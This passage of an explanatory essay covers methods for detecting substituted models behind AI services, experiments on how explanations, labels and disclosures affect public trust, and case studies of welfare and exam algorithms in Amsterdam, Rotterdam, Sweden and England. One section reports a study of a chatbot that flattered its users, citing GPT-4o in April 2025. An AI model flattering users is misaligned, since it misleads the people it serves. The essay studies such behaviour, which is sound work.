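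The formula assumes that the inspector knows the 90% exactly. If she has to estimate it from a sample of the same size, she needs about 217 questions for each model, even with the 10-point gap. IFPG's comparison of Claude's two routes estimated both error rates from samples, so it would have needed about 550 questions on each route to tell a 33% error rate from a 25% one with the same reliability.

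In practice, substituted models can be easy or very hard to detect. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the three resellers tested. A few dozen questions would reveal a gap that large. Eleven of 24 connections also failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers, though Zhang and colleagues warn that this result supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it.

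Compressed copies are much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on a standard knowledge test and a compressed version scored 77.84%. An inspector would need an estimated 135,000 questions to tell them apart. Programs trained to recognise the compressed models' writing did no better than guessing. An operator can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so inspectors need unpublished questions that look like ordinary use.

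An operator can also cheat by replacing only some of the answers. If 10% of requests go to the model that gets 80% right, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89%, and the inspector needs about 8,000 questions to detect the drop. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that avoids this problem by examining each answer separately. The inspector runs her own copy of the claimed model and uses it to calculate how improbable each answer from the service is. An honest operator's settings may make all the answers somewhat more or less predictable, so the test first corrects for any shift in the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still very improbable and flags the service if there are too many.

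With 200 requests, the test cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics chip. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model produced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But the test never detected the substitute at that rate when it was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. Of the substitutes tested, this one was the closest to an unannounced update.

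Members of the public cannot use this method on Claude or ChatGPT because it requires the claimed model's weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) explores an alternative for closed services that relies on the reasoning summaries they display. An auditor with secure access to the weights could also run the 200-request test on the live service. She would have to repeat it, because a pass today doesn't show that the service will run the same model tomorrow. A year of daily tests would cost less than $60 in fees, but at the highest false-alarm rate they would mistakenly flag the service about 25 times, so the auditor should test again after an alarm before anyone accuses the operator.

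## Do people trust a system more when they are shown more?

Few users of a chatbot would ever open a record of daily checks on whether its model had changed. An experiment is needed to find out whether reading it would make them trust the chatbot more. The OECD could only ask people what they expected of government AI, but an experimenter can give information to some people, withhold it from others and compare their answers. The results depend heavily on what information people are given.

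### Reasons for a decision

Researchers have studied explanations most, and on average people trust a system somewhat more when it is easier to explain. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. At that correlation, if a group were split in half by how easy they find a system to understand, about 56% of the half who find it easier would have above-average trust in it, against 44% of the other half.

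Most of the 90 studies measured trust by questionnaire, so some of that connection may exist because people who already like a system also rate its explanations more highly. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who gets an explanation.

Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) compared explaining an algorithm's result with making the algorithm itself accessible, two things that people calling for transparency often conflate. The scenarios were a government's refusal of a visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanation raised trust more than access did, and some of the extra trust went to the human decision-maker as well as the algorithm. But the effects differed between the scenarios, so a finding about visas may not apply to welfare.

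FORRT's entry on *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, in an online atlas of replications, records a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues as mixed. Explanations raised trust again, but this time access to the algorithm mattered too. A government that cared only about being trusted may therefore be wrong to conclude from the original experiment that it should write good explanations and keep the algorithm closed, so that nobody outside could check them.

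Explanations of any kind also seem to raise trust. For *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2024) built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations. They tested it on 717 people, explaining to some the procedure behind a recommendation, to others the reasons for it, and to others both. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that told people how to get the result they wanted, the kind that Pamuk worries about. The researchers concluded that explanations in any form strengthen trust, perhaps because people notice that the government has made an effort.

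If people respond to effort, a poor explanation could raise trust as much as a good one. These experiments varied the kind of explanation but not whether it was true. CK had reason to doubt the explanation of her score only because she could compare it with her good credit standing, and most people have nothing to compare an explanation with.

The gains are smaller when the explanation is about a system in general. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, surveyed representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six systems in areas such as finance, health and online shopping. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to let the systems decide, mainly because they felt better about the systems and less because their beliefs about them changed. Their worries about privacy persisted.

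Explanations may do more to build trust among people who start out hostile to AI. In the online experiment reported in *AI algorithm transparency, pipelines for trust not prisms* (2025), people with a negative attitude to AI tended to distrust a company that used it. This tendency was weaker when the company was open about its algorithm, particularly among people who cared about the issue.

A far larger effect appeared when people could question the system. In the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants worked through 15 loan decisions with each AI system they tried. Average trust was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with one that took account of the context, and 4.22 with an interactive one. The gap between the first and last is about 1.8 standard deviations, while a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to a gap of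 about 0.4. This result is surprising, and someone should replicate it before anyone relies on it. The participants were also users of the system, while CK could not question hers. Novices, who make up most of the public, responded most to whether there was an explanation at all, while experts adjusted their trust to the quality of the system.

### Good results and fair procedures

Much of what an inspector can learn is about how a system was built, and people seem to care less about that than about their own result. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) studied 579 people in the United States who did small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They told these workers that the site was testing an algorithm to decide who earned a qualification for better-paid work. Each worker read an invented account of how the organisation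 had built the algorithm, saw its error rates for different groups, and then received a pass or fail that was in fact random. The researchers measured how fair the workers thought the process was, on a 7-point scale, but did not measure trust.

Workers who failed rated the process 1.04 points less fair than those who passed. Unequal error rates, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, lowered the rating by only 0.41 points. Facts about the algorithm's development together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. They covered who built it, whether it used machine learning or experts' rules, whether staff considered its decisions case by case, and whether the organisation published its methods and accuracy. Workers who read that the organisation published them rated the process 0.15 points less fair than those who read that it published nothing. That difference could be due to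 chance, but the margin of error allows for a gain of at most about 0.07 points.

Two facts about the process did matter when the error rates were unequal. The unequal rates did far more damage if an outside company had built the algorithm than if the organisation's own computer scientists had. They also did about half a point more damage if the organisation published details. The second result is less certain, because Wang and colleagues tested ten combinations of this kind. Even if none had a real effect, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would look significant. If the result holds, it is a reason to publish, because people judged a biased algorithm more harshly when its owner published details.

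Customer surveys are also a poor guide to fairness, because people's opinion of a system depends strongly on whether it passed or failed them. A lender that asks its borrowers about its scoring model, for example, hears mainly from people the model accepted.

The outcome also mattered most in Martin and Waldman's *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), which measured legitimacy instead of fairness. In nine surveys of about 380 to 540 people each, they described computer decisions about matters such as hiring, insurance claims and music playlists. People rated their agreement that each decision was legitimate on a scale from −100 to 100. In the survey that varied only the type of decision and its outcome, a bad outcome lowered the rating by about 44 points. In another, basing the decision partly on race lowered it by about 40.

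Safeguards had much smaller effects. The table compares ratings with each safeguard to ratings when the organisation only told people that a computer had made the decision.

| Safeguard | Survey that did not state the outcome | Survey that stated the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | +4.5 | +8.3 |
| Yearly outside audit for bias | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| Professional overseeing the system | −6.5 | −0.4 (could be chance) |
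| Impact assessment | −6.6 | −4.6 |

An outside audit is the safeguard closest to inspection. Mentioning one raised ratings by 3 points in one survey and lowered them by 3 points in the other. A right of appeal raised ratings more, especially when the outcome was bad. Bad outcomes had an average rating of about −4 in the survey that mentioned no safeguards, and 18 in the later survey when there was an appeal. The appeal made no significant difference to ratings of good outcomes. People rated decisions based partly on race well below zero whether or not there was an appeal.

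The people in these surveys were judging decisions about strangers, but the difference between an appeal and an audit makes sense from the position of someone the system has refused. An appeal lets that person contest their own case, while an audit checks the whole system, and they may never hear what it found. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which summarises research on AI in welfare decisions, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change benefit recipients' basic rejection of such systems.

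### Labels and visible enforcement

A label might build trust where a sentence about an audit does not, since people can take it in at a glance. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) studied labels showing the public that an AI system has passed an audit. They interviewed 12 people, surveyed a census-matched sample of 302, and came to see labels as a promising way to help build trust.

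Later evidence is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found that AI certification labels had no effect. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) mentions research in which labels raised trust in AI, but concludes that they don't always do so. One proposed reason is a "trust tipping point", beyond which a label adds nothing because people already think well enough of the system.

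In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The wording made no significant difference to how they judged three scenarios, but those who read "trustworthy" rated the AI as more benevolent.

Visible enforcement, which Knowles and Richards expected to build trust, may build more trust than a label. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues tested a similar idea, though not with AI, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (2019). They assigned a representative sample of 1,546 Dutch adults to read about the regulator of financial markets, schools or health care. A control group read only a general description of the agency. The others also read that the agency had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a year to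 improve and then punished it. Some of them also read about the reasons, the procedure or both.

Reading about the case raised trust in the schools and health care regulators but had no significant effect on trust in the financial regulator. The overall effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in trust. Adding the reasons helped only with the schools regulator, whose decision people found the hardest of the three. The financial regulator was also the least familiar, and only 28% of people said they had a reasonably good idea of what it did. The researchers suspect that finance is too abstract for one case to make the regulator feel closer. If so, a regulator of AI may have the same difficulty.

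The experiment supports Knowles and Richards on one point, since news of enforcement reassured people more than it alarmed them. But the story made the agency look good, patient at first and then firm. An equally open account of inspectors who missed a violation for years could well have lowered trust. The researchers also asked about trust in the regulator, and people could trust a schools inspectorate more while trusting the school it punished less.

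People's trust in a system can depend more on who made it than on how much they are shown about it. Atf and Lewis describe a project by Cech and Wagner in Vienna, where local people helped create a digital tool that showed each user's carbon footprint. Detailed explanations of the calculation had little effect on their trust. They trusted the tool largely because researchers, not a for-profit company, had made it.

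### Explanations that nobody reads

People can also gain confidence from information they never look at. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing an explanation was available made people feel empowered, which gave them a false sense of understanding the algorithm. This could then lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A link to X's published code might have this effect on people who never open it, whether or not the release contains the model.

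Ostinelli and colleagues tested access to an explanation, while Grimmelikhuijsen tested access to an algorithm, which most people could not read. This difference could explain the apparent conflict with Grimmelikhuijsen's finding that access increases trust less than explanation does.

The people in Ostinelli and colleagues' experiments thought they knew what they would see because they had the chance to look. This illusion need not affect someone who relies on an auditor to read the documents, as Knowles and Richards propose, because that person can trust the arrangement and still know that they do not understand the system.

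People have a stronger form of this illusion about each other. In 2013 Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty in the United States to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, received a six-year sentence based partly on an algorithm's assessment that he was likely to reoffend. He appealed because the algorithm was secret and he could not find out how it had reached that assessment. Judges also assess defendants without explaining how, and Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked in *The Human Black-Box* (2022) why this bothers people less.

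In three experiments with about 400 people each, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm makes a certain decision. Half first had to explain the process in detail.

| Decision | Who decides | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
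| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| How good a job applicant's video interview is | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Whether a scan shows disease | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain the process made people less confident that they understood either the human or the algorithm, but the drop was much larger for the human. Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that a judge or radiologist does something similar. In a further experiment, people who were asked to describe how they differed from a radiologist overrated their understanding of the radiologist by only 0.36 points, compared with 1.06 points without this task. The task did not significantly change how much people overrated their understanding of the algorithm.

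Bonezzi and colleagues also found that this illusion leads people to trust human decisions more than algorithmic ones. The public may therefore prefer human decisions partly because people overestimate how well they understand human judgement. An agency could narrow the gap by pointing out how little people know about how its officials decide, but that would probably lower trust in the officials without raising trust in the algorithm.

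### Telling people what is wrong

People who disclose that they used AI can lose others' trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) summarises 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found this effect, which they attribute to a loss of perceived legitimacy. Other studies found similar losses of trust in news, while in advertising disclosure raised trust in some cases and lowered it in others. Where disclosure lowers trust, it penalises honesty, because people who hide their use of AI lose no trust unless someone finds out.

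The amount of detail people get also affects their trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 participants read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed account of how AI had helped to write them. Only the detailed account lowered trust, as measured by questionnaires and by how many people chose to subscribe. Both kinds of disclosure led readers to check sources more often, and the detailed one had the larger effect. About two-thirds of the participants said they preferred detailed disclosures, but a publisher that wanted to keep subscribers would choose the single line. The sample is small, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

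A warning can lower trust without making people more careful. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to flatter its users, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. One group saw no label. The others saw a label that identified the chatbot as an AI, one that also disclosed the flattery, or one that added a description of the flattery's impact.

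The plain AI label made no detectable difference. Both warnings about flattery lowered moral trust in the system, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and trust in its performance by 0.11. A difference of 0.18 is small. A randomly chosen person from the warned group would be less trusting than a randomly chosen person from the unlabelled group about 55% of the time. The labels had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice. If OpenAI had attached a similar warning to its update, users might have thought slightly worse of GPT-4o but still been swayed by it.

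Effects were larger when the subject was government. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail risk assessment. For each task, people read one of five versions. The first described officials doing the work as they do now. The second described AI doing the work and listed the benefits. The other three also listed the benefits but added a paragraph about one drawback: that the government would come to depend on AI, that people might be unable to contest its decisions, or that nobody could properly assess how it reached them.

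| Version | Average sense of having lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | about 4.50 |
| Benefits, and decisions hard to contest | 5.36 |
| Benefits, and dependence on AI | 5.43 |
| Benefits, and an opaque system | 5.43 |

Average trust in government was 3.21 among people who read about officials and 3.71 among those who read about AI and its benefits, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Even so, the people who read about AI and its benefits felt they had less control. Mentioning any one of the drawbacks lowered trust below that of the people who read about officials, even though the text still listed all the benefits. At least about two-thirds of the people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

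Wuttke and colleagues use the term "failure by success" for a pattern in which a government introduces AI, people like the faster service, and then they learn about the drawbacks as its use spreads. The experiment shows that people react badly to hearing about the drawbacks, but it cannot show that they would notice the benefits first or that those benefits would hide the drawbacks.

The comparison with officials also favours the officials. The versions with drawbacks described how hard it is to scrutinise an AI system, but the first version gave no similar warning about tax officials. Given what Bonezzi and colleagues found, readers probably assumed that the officials followed a sound process, even though the readers could not have described it. A fairer test would also include officials who do not explain their decisions. It would show how much trust readers lose because of AI, and how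 much they lose on learning that anyone has power over them without having to explain its use.

The experiment also tested reports of opacity, not opacity itself. People who read about opacity trusted the government less, but a government that kept the same opaque system and did not mention it could have had the higher trust of the second group. The result therefore gives officials a reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to keep quiet about it, which is easier.

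### Outside the experiment

Almost everyone in these experiments judged a made-up case, usually about somebody else. Such judgements may be unreliable, because people who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for a realistic answer, according to the Max Planck Society's summary. The study by Wang and colleagues was more realistic, because the workers in it believed that an algorithm had really judged them.

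Participants also answered immediately after they were given the information. Wuttke and colleagues asked whether people could trust the government "in this country" after they had read a short text about a service that might not exist. Such a text is very unlikely to have given people a lasting new opinion of the British government, and some may have been answering about the government in the text. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues described only one violation and its punishment, while Knowles and Richards think trust forms over many encounters with an institution. The effect of one reassuring case could fade as people forget it, or grow as similar cases follow.

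What people say about their trust can also differ from what they do. The flattering chatbot kept its influence over people who had come to think less of it. Information about a system may also change behaviour without changing stated trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* covers mathematical proofs that an automated investment adviser meets its specification, and its subtitle raises the possibility that they are "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior". Behaviour is a poor measure of trust for someone like Mary Louis, who had no way to avoid the scoring company. She could complain, sue or vote, but few of these experiments would have detected a change in her willingness to do so.

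Experiments are also a small part of the research on public attitudes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies, of which nearly 60% were surveys and only 12.4% were survey experiments. More than a quarter were about the United States. The word "trust" appeared over 100 times in the average paper, but only about a tenth of the papers focused on it. Researchers often use fairness, legitimacy, a sense of control and willingness to delegate as proxies for trust, and Wuttke and colleagues' results show that these do not always change together.

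Many of these studies also treat more trust as a success, although whether the trust is warranted depends on the system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes a more useful design. The researchers showed lay users the predictions of an AI system for detecting skin cancer, asked how much they trusted it and how accurate they thought it was, and compared the answers with its measured accuracy. A fall in trust can then count as an improvement if users had trusted the system too much.

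The largest difference from ordinary life may be that the participants had to pay attention. Wuttke and colleagues disabled the continue button for 30 seconds while people read each text. Wang and colleagues kept workers on the description until they had answered questions about it correctly. Lenders don't require this of borrowers. If one customer in 50 read a lender's explanation, and it raised those readers' trust by half a point, average trust among all customers would rise by a hundredth of a point. The false sense of understanding that Ostinelli and colleagues found requires no reading, so it could affect many more customers than the explanation itself.

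Other people will hear about a system only from the news, and a journalist will have chosen what they hear.

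## What happened to trust when governments opened their systems, or refused to?

Outside experiments, the agency that runs a government system usually decides what people learn about it. Amsterdam let outsiders examine a model for detecting welfare fraud before using it. Rotterdam gave reporters most of the files of a similar model, partly under threat of court action, and accidentally released the rest. Sweden's social insurance agency refused almost every request to see its model. On the day students received their grades, England's exam regulator published a detailed account of how it had calculated them. All four systems had serious faults, and the authorities have since withdrawn them.

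### The scandal behind the Dutch cases

Amsterdam's project met suspicion that began with a different system. In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud among parents receiving childcare benefits. It disproportionately targeted families with dual nationality or a migrant background, and according to the OECD it led officials to wrongly accuse 26,000 families. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation also published in MIT Technology Review, gives a higher count of nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Drimble's *Rotterdam telt met 11.000 gezinnen de meeste gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal* (2026) reports more than 11,000 affected families in Rotterdam alone. The accusations put families in debt, and the Dutch government resigned over them in 2021.

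Amsterdam had to deal with the consequences of the childcare system even though it had not run it. Paul de Koning, who managed the city's pilot, thought the people advising it on behalf of benefit recipients feared another scandal. Governments outside the Netherlands face this problem too. When the OECD reviewed 200 government uses of AI, it identified public resistance as a possible obstacle in almost half, and attributed some of the concern to earlier failures.

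Dutch welfare recipients also had reasons for distrust that involved no algorithm. In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a single mother, learned that a neighbour who worked for the welfare office had been secretly recording a male friend's visits. The office cut her benefits, and she had to go to court to get them back. The childcare scandal therefore probably deepened a distrust of officials that was already justified.

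### Amsterdam opened its model before using it

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to do the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

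The city chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to the inputs. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

In late 2021 the developers explained the model's data and purpose to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that analysing so much personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to treating a person's age as a sign of risk, according to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Elected city councillors heard about it only in March 2023, the month the city had planned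 to start the pilot.

When reporters asked for the code and documents behind Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm, the city sent them at once. Privacy law prevented it from sharing data on real applicants, so the reporters wrote their own tests, and officials ran them on the data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that the city could have supplied false numbers, though the reporters saw no sign of it. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. Still, it went beyond disclosure by letting the reporters choose the tests.

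The city's own tests had shown that the first version of the model was biased. The figures below are the reporters' results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, converted to rates per 1,000 people in each group.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| People the model flagged | 346 | 530 |
| People it flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 40% | 33% |
| Chance of a flag for someone whose application was in order | 26% | 44% |

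In three of the four rows, the model appears harder on non-Dutch applicants. In the third, it appears harder on Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. The city aimed to equalise the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Someone else could reasonably have chosen the fourth, which describes the risk to a person who has done nothing wrong. No model could have satisfied everyone, because the groups differed in how many applications deserved investigation, and when groups differ in this way, narrowing one gap tends to widen another. Pamuk objects to leaving fairness to auditors for this reason, but in Amsterdam outsiders could at least see which definition the city had picked.

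The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had made real errors, for example, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. The gap in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the model became less fair to parents, and the city had not checked how it treated them.

In the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was barely better than they were at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, so the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

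The city's own evaluation was more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to work better than the old method and produce fewer wrong flags, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. One reason for the disagreement may be the lack of a good comparison. Lighthouse Reports believes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but according to MIT Technology Review, a person reviewed the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results on earlier applications.

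The verdict of "inconclusive" on bias is easier to defend. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men, about the rate for Dutch applicants in the earlier test. A rate 22% higher for women would be about 17%. With 800 people in each group, a model that treated men and women alike would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in 11 by chance. The pilot was too small to show whether the model discriminated against women.

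In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the project, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimates it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who worked on the project, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, was last edited in September 2025. It marks the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate, so a resident who relied on that page would think the city had abandoned a successful model.

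### Rotterdam's model, in pieces

Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients for years before outsiders could examine it. From 2017 the city scored its roughly 30,000 recipients with a system from the consulting firm Accenture, and each year it selected about 1,000 of those with the highest scores for investigation. The model had 315 inputs, 54 of which were caseworkers' subjective judgements. For one comment field, it recorded only whether a caseworker had written something, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

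The people the algorithm scored knew very little about it. Auditors found that citizens could not tell whether it had flagged them, according to the Pulitzer Center. It ranked one welfare recipient, a Moroccan-born mother called Imane, as high risk. She went through repeated investigations that found nothing wrong but affected her health, which gave her good reason to distrust the welfare office whether or not she knew about the algorithm.

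Auditors did more than journalists to end the model's use. In 2021 Rotterdam's internal auditors and then its independent audit office called for more transparency about the model and safeguards against bias. The audit office also warned that some inputs could stand in for protected characteristics. The city argued that risk scores spared other recipients from unnecessary checks. The trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) replied that this did not make up for biased treatment of one group. The city stopped using the model around the end of that year. MIT Technology Review later credited reporters with forcing the suspension, but their investigation came out more than a year after it.

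The reporters added a detailed public account of how the model had worked. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 requests for information across a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code, and it handed over the trained model when it faced possible court action. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) explains that the reporters got the training data by luck, when officials sent them charts without realising that the data were in the charts' source code.

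With all three pieces, the reporters could change one fact about a person and see what happened. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which WIRED also published, starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th out of 30,000. Anyone ranked above about 27,000 risked investigation.

| Change to the person | New rank |
|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 21,357 |
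| Has two children | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 28,717 |

None of these changes is evidence of fraud, but together they would have put a woman at risk of investigation. The training data help explain such results. They covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, some after anonymous tips, so they partly reflected whom neighbours and officials had suspected. Only 52 of these people were under 27, while a number proportional to that age group's share of welfare recipients would have been about 880. Even so, being young raised scores more than any other attribute.

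Rotterdam would not release the results that would have shown whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often. The reporters could therefore show that the model treated groups differently, and argue from its design that the differences were poorly justified, but they could not measure how often it was wrong about each group.

Rotterdam had meanwhile begun work on a replacement. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023), the city's privacy assessment, set out plans to train it only on people the city had checked at random, which would remove the influence of tips and hunches. The developers also wanted to be able to explain each person's score. The city was still working on the replacement when the reporters published in March 2023, but later cancelled it. According to its entry in the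 Dutch Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city did so because nobody could rule out bias. The publicity may have influenced the decision, but the audits had raised the same concern two years earlier.

While it planned the replacement, Rotterdam chose people for checks at random, which meant calling in many people who had nothing to correct. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'* (2024), a letter to the city council, reports that the person's benefits were lawful in 89% of checks in 2023. Half of the people in the old training data had broken the rules, which suggests how unrepresentative those data were. In the same letter, the city promised that from 2025 people could rate their check afterwards. Those ratings could show how people feel about the checks, but not how their trust changed when the city dropped the model, because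 that happened three years earlier.

### Sweden's agency said no

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, introduced machine learning in 2013 to decide whose benefit claims to investigate. It used the system on parents who claim money for staying home with a sick child, among others. Lighthouse Reports asked for information in October 2021 and over the next three years sent dozens of requests and went to court twice. The agency refused nearly everything, including figures already printed in its annual reports. It argued that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection, which may justify hiding a model's weights but hardly justifies withholding published statistics.

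The reporters found another way to examine the model. In 2018 the agency's official supervisor, ISF, had concluded from the agency's own data that the model did not treat claimants equally, but the agency rejected this conclusion. Lighthouse Reports' *Behind a veil of secrecy, the social security agency deploys discriminatory algorithms* (2024) describes how the reporters and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* obtained the data behind ISF's report, which covered more than 6,000 people the model had flagged in 2017. They found that the model picked out too many women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a degree. Members of these groups who had done nothing wrong were also more likely to come under suspicion.

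Unlike the reporters in Rotterdam, they never had the model, so they could measure its effects for a single year but could not trace them to particular inputs. The agency could also say that the seven-year-old data described an old version of the model, and outsiders could not check whether that was true.

The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model for these claims a little over a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), a two-page decision from November, closed the case because the processing IMY had meant to examine had ended. The parents the agency had investigated still do not know whether the model was lawful, because IMY did not rule on it.

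Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the agency gave two reasons for the suspension other than the inquiry. It wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law, and it now received absence data from employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate. The timing makes the inquiry look like the cause, but outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. In a 2026 report, the agency, Försäkringskassan, still lists greater use of "responsible AI" among its guiding principles.

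Secrecy did not obviously damage the agency's standing for most of this period. Lighthouse Reports itself notes that Sweden still has high public trust. But that trust could hardly reflect how well the model worked, because the people flagged by the model did not know about it.

### England published its method and still faced a revolt

The government cancelled England's 2020 school exams because of the pandemic, and ministers asked Ofqual, the exams regulator, to produce grades that roughly followed the pattern of earlier years. Ofqual calculated A-level grades, which universities use to choose students, with a statistical method rather than a trained AI model. Everyone affected learned their result on the same morning. The case is relevant here because Ofqual disclosed so much.

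Teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Except in small classes, Ofqual used the rankings but not the proposed grades. It based the number of each grade a school received on the school's results over the previous three years, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. If a tenth of a school's students had usually earned the top grade in a subject, the two highest-ranked students in a class of 20 would receive it. If nobody at the school had earned the top grade in those years, even an outstanding student would probably miss it.

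Ofqual used teachers' proposed grades for the smallest classes because past results are a poor guide to how a class of four will do. The teachers' grades tended to be more generous, and small classes were more common in private schools. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

Ofqual published this method in a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, 13 August 2020, so outsiders could study it in detail only after it had produced the grades. Ofqual had consulted the public on the general approach in the spring, and in July a committee of MPs had urged it to publish the full model immediately to leave time for scrutiny. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts, but they declined to take part because they thought the confidentiality agreement would stop them from commenting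 publicly.

The method had lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers proposed. Students protested outside the education ministry, and on 17 August the government gave way and let students have their teacher's grade if it was higher. About 38% of grades were then A or above, up from about 25% the year before. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the method had done much of what ministers wanted.

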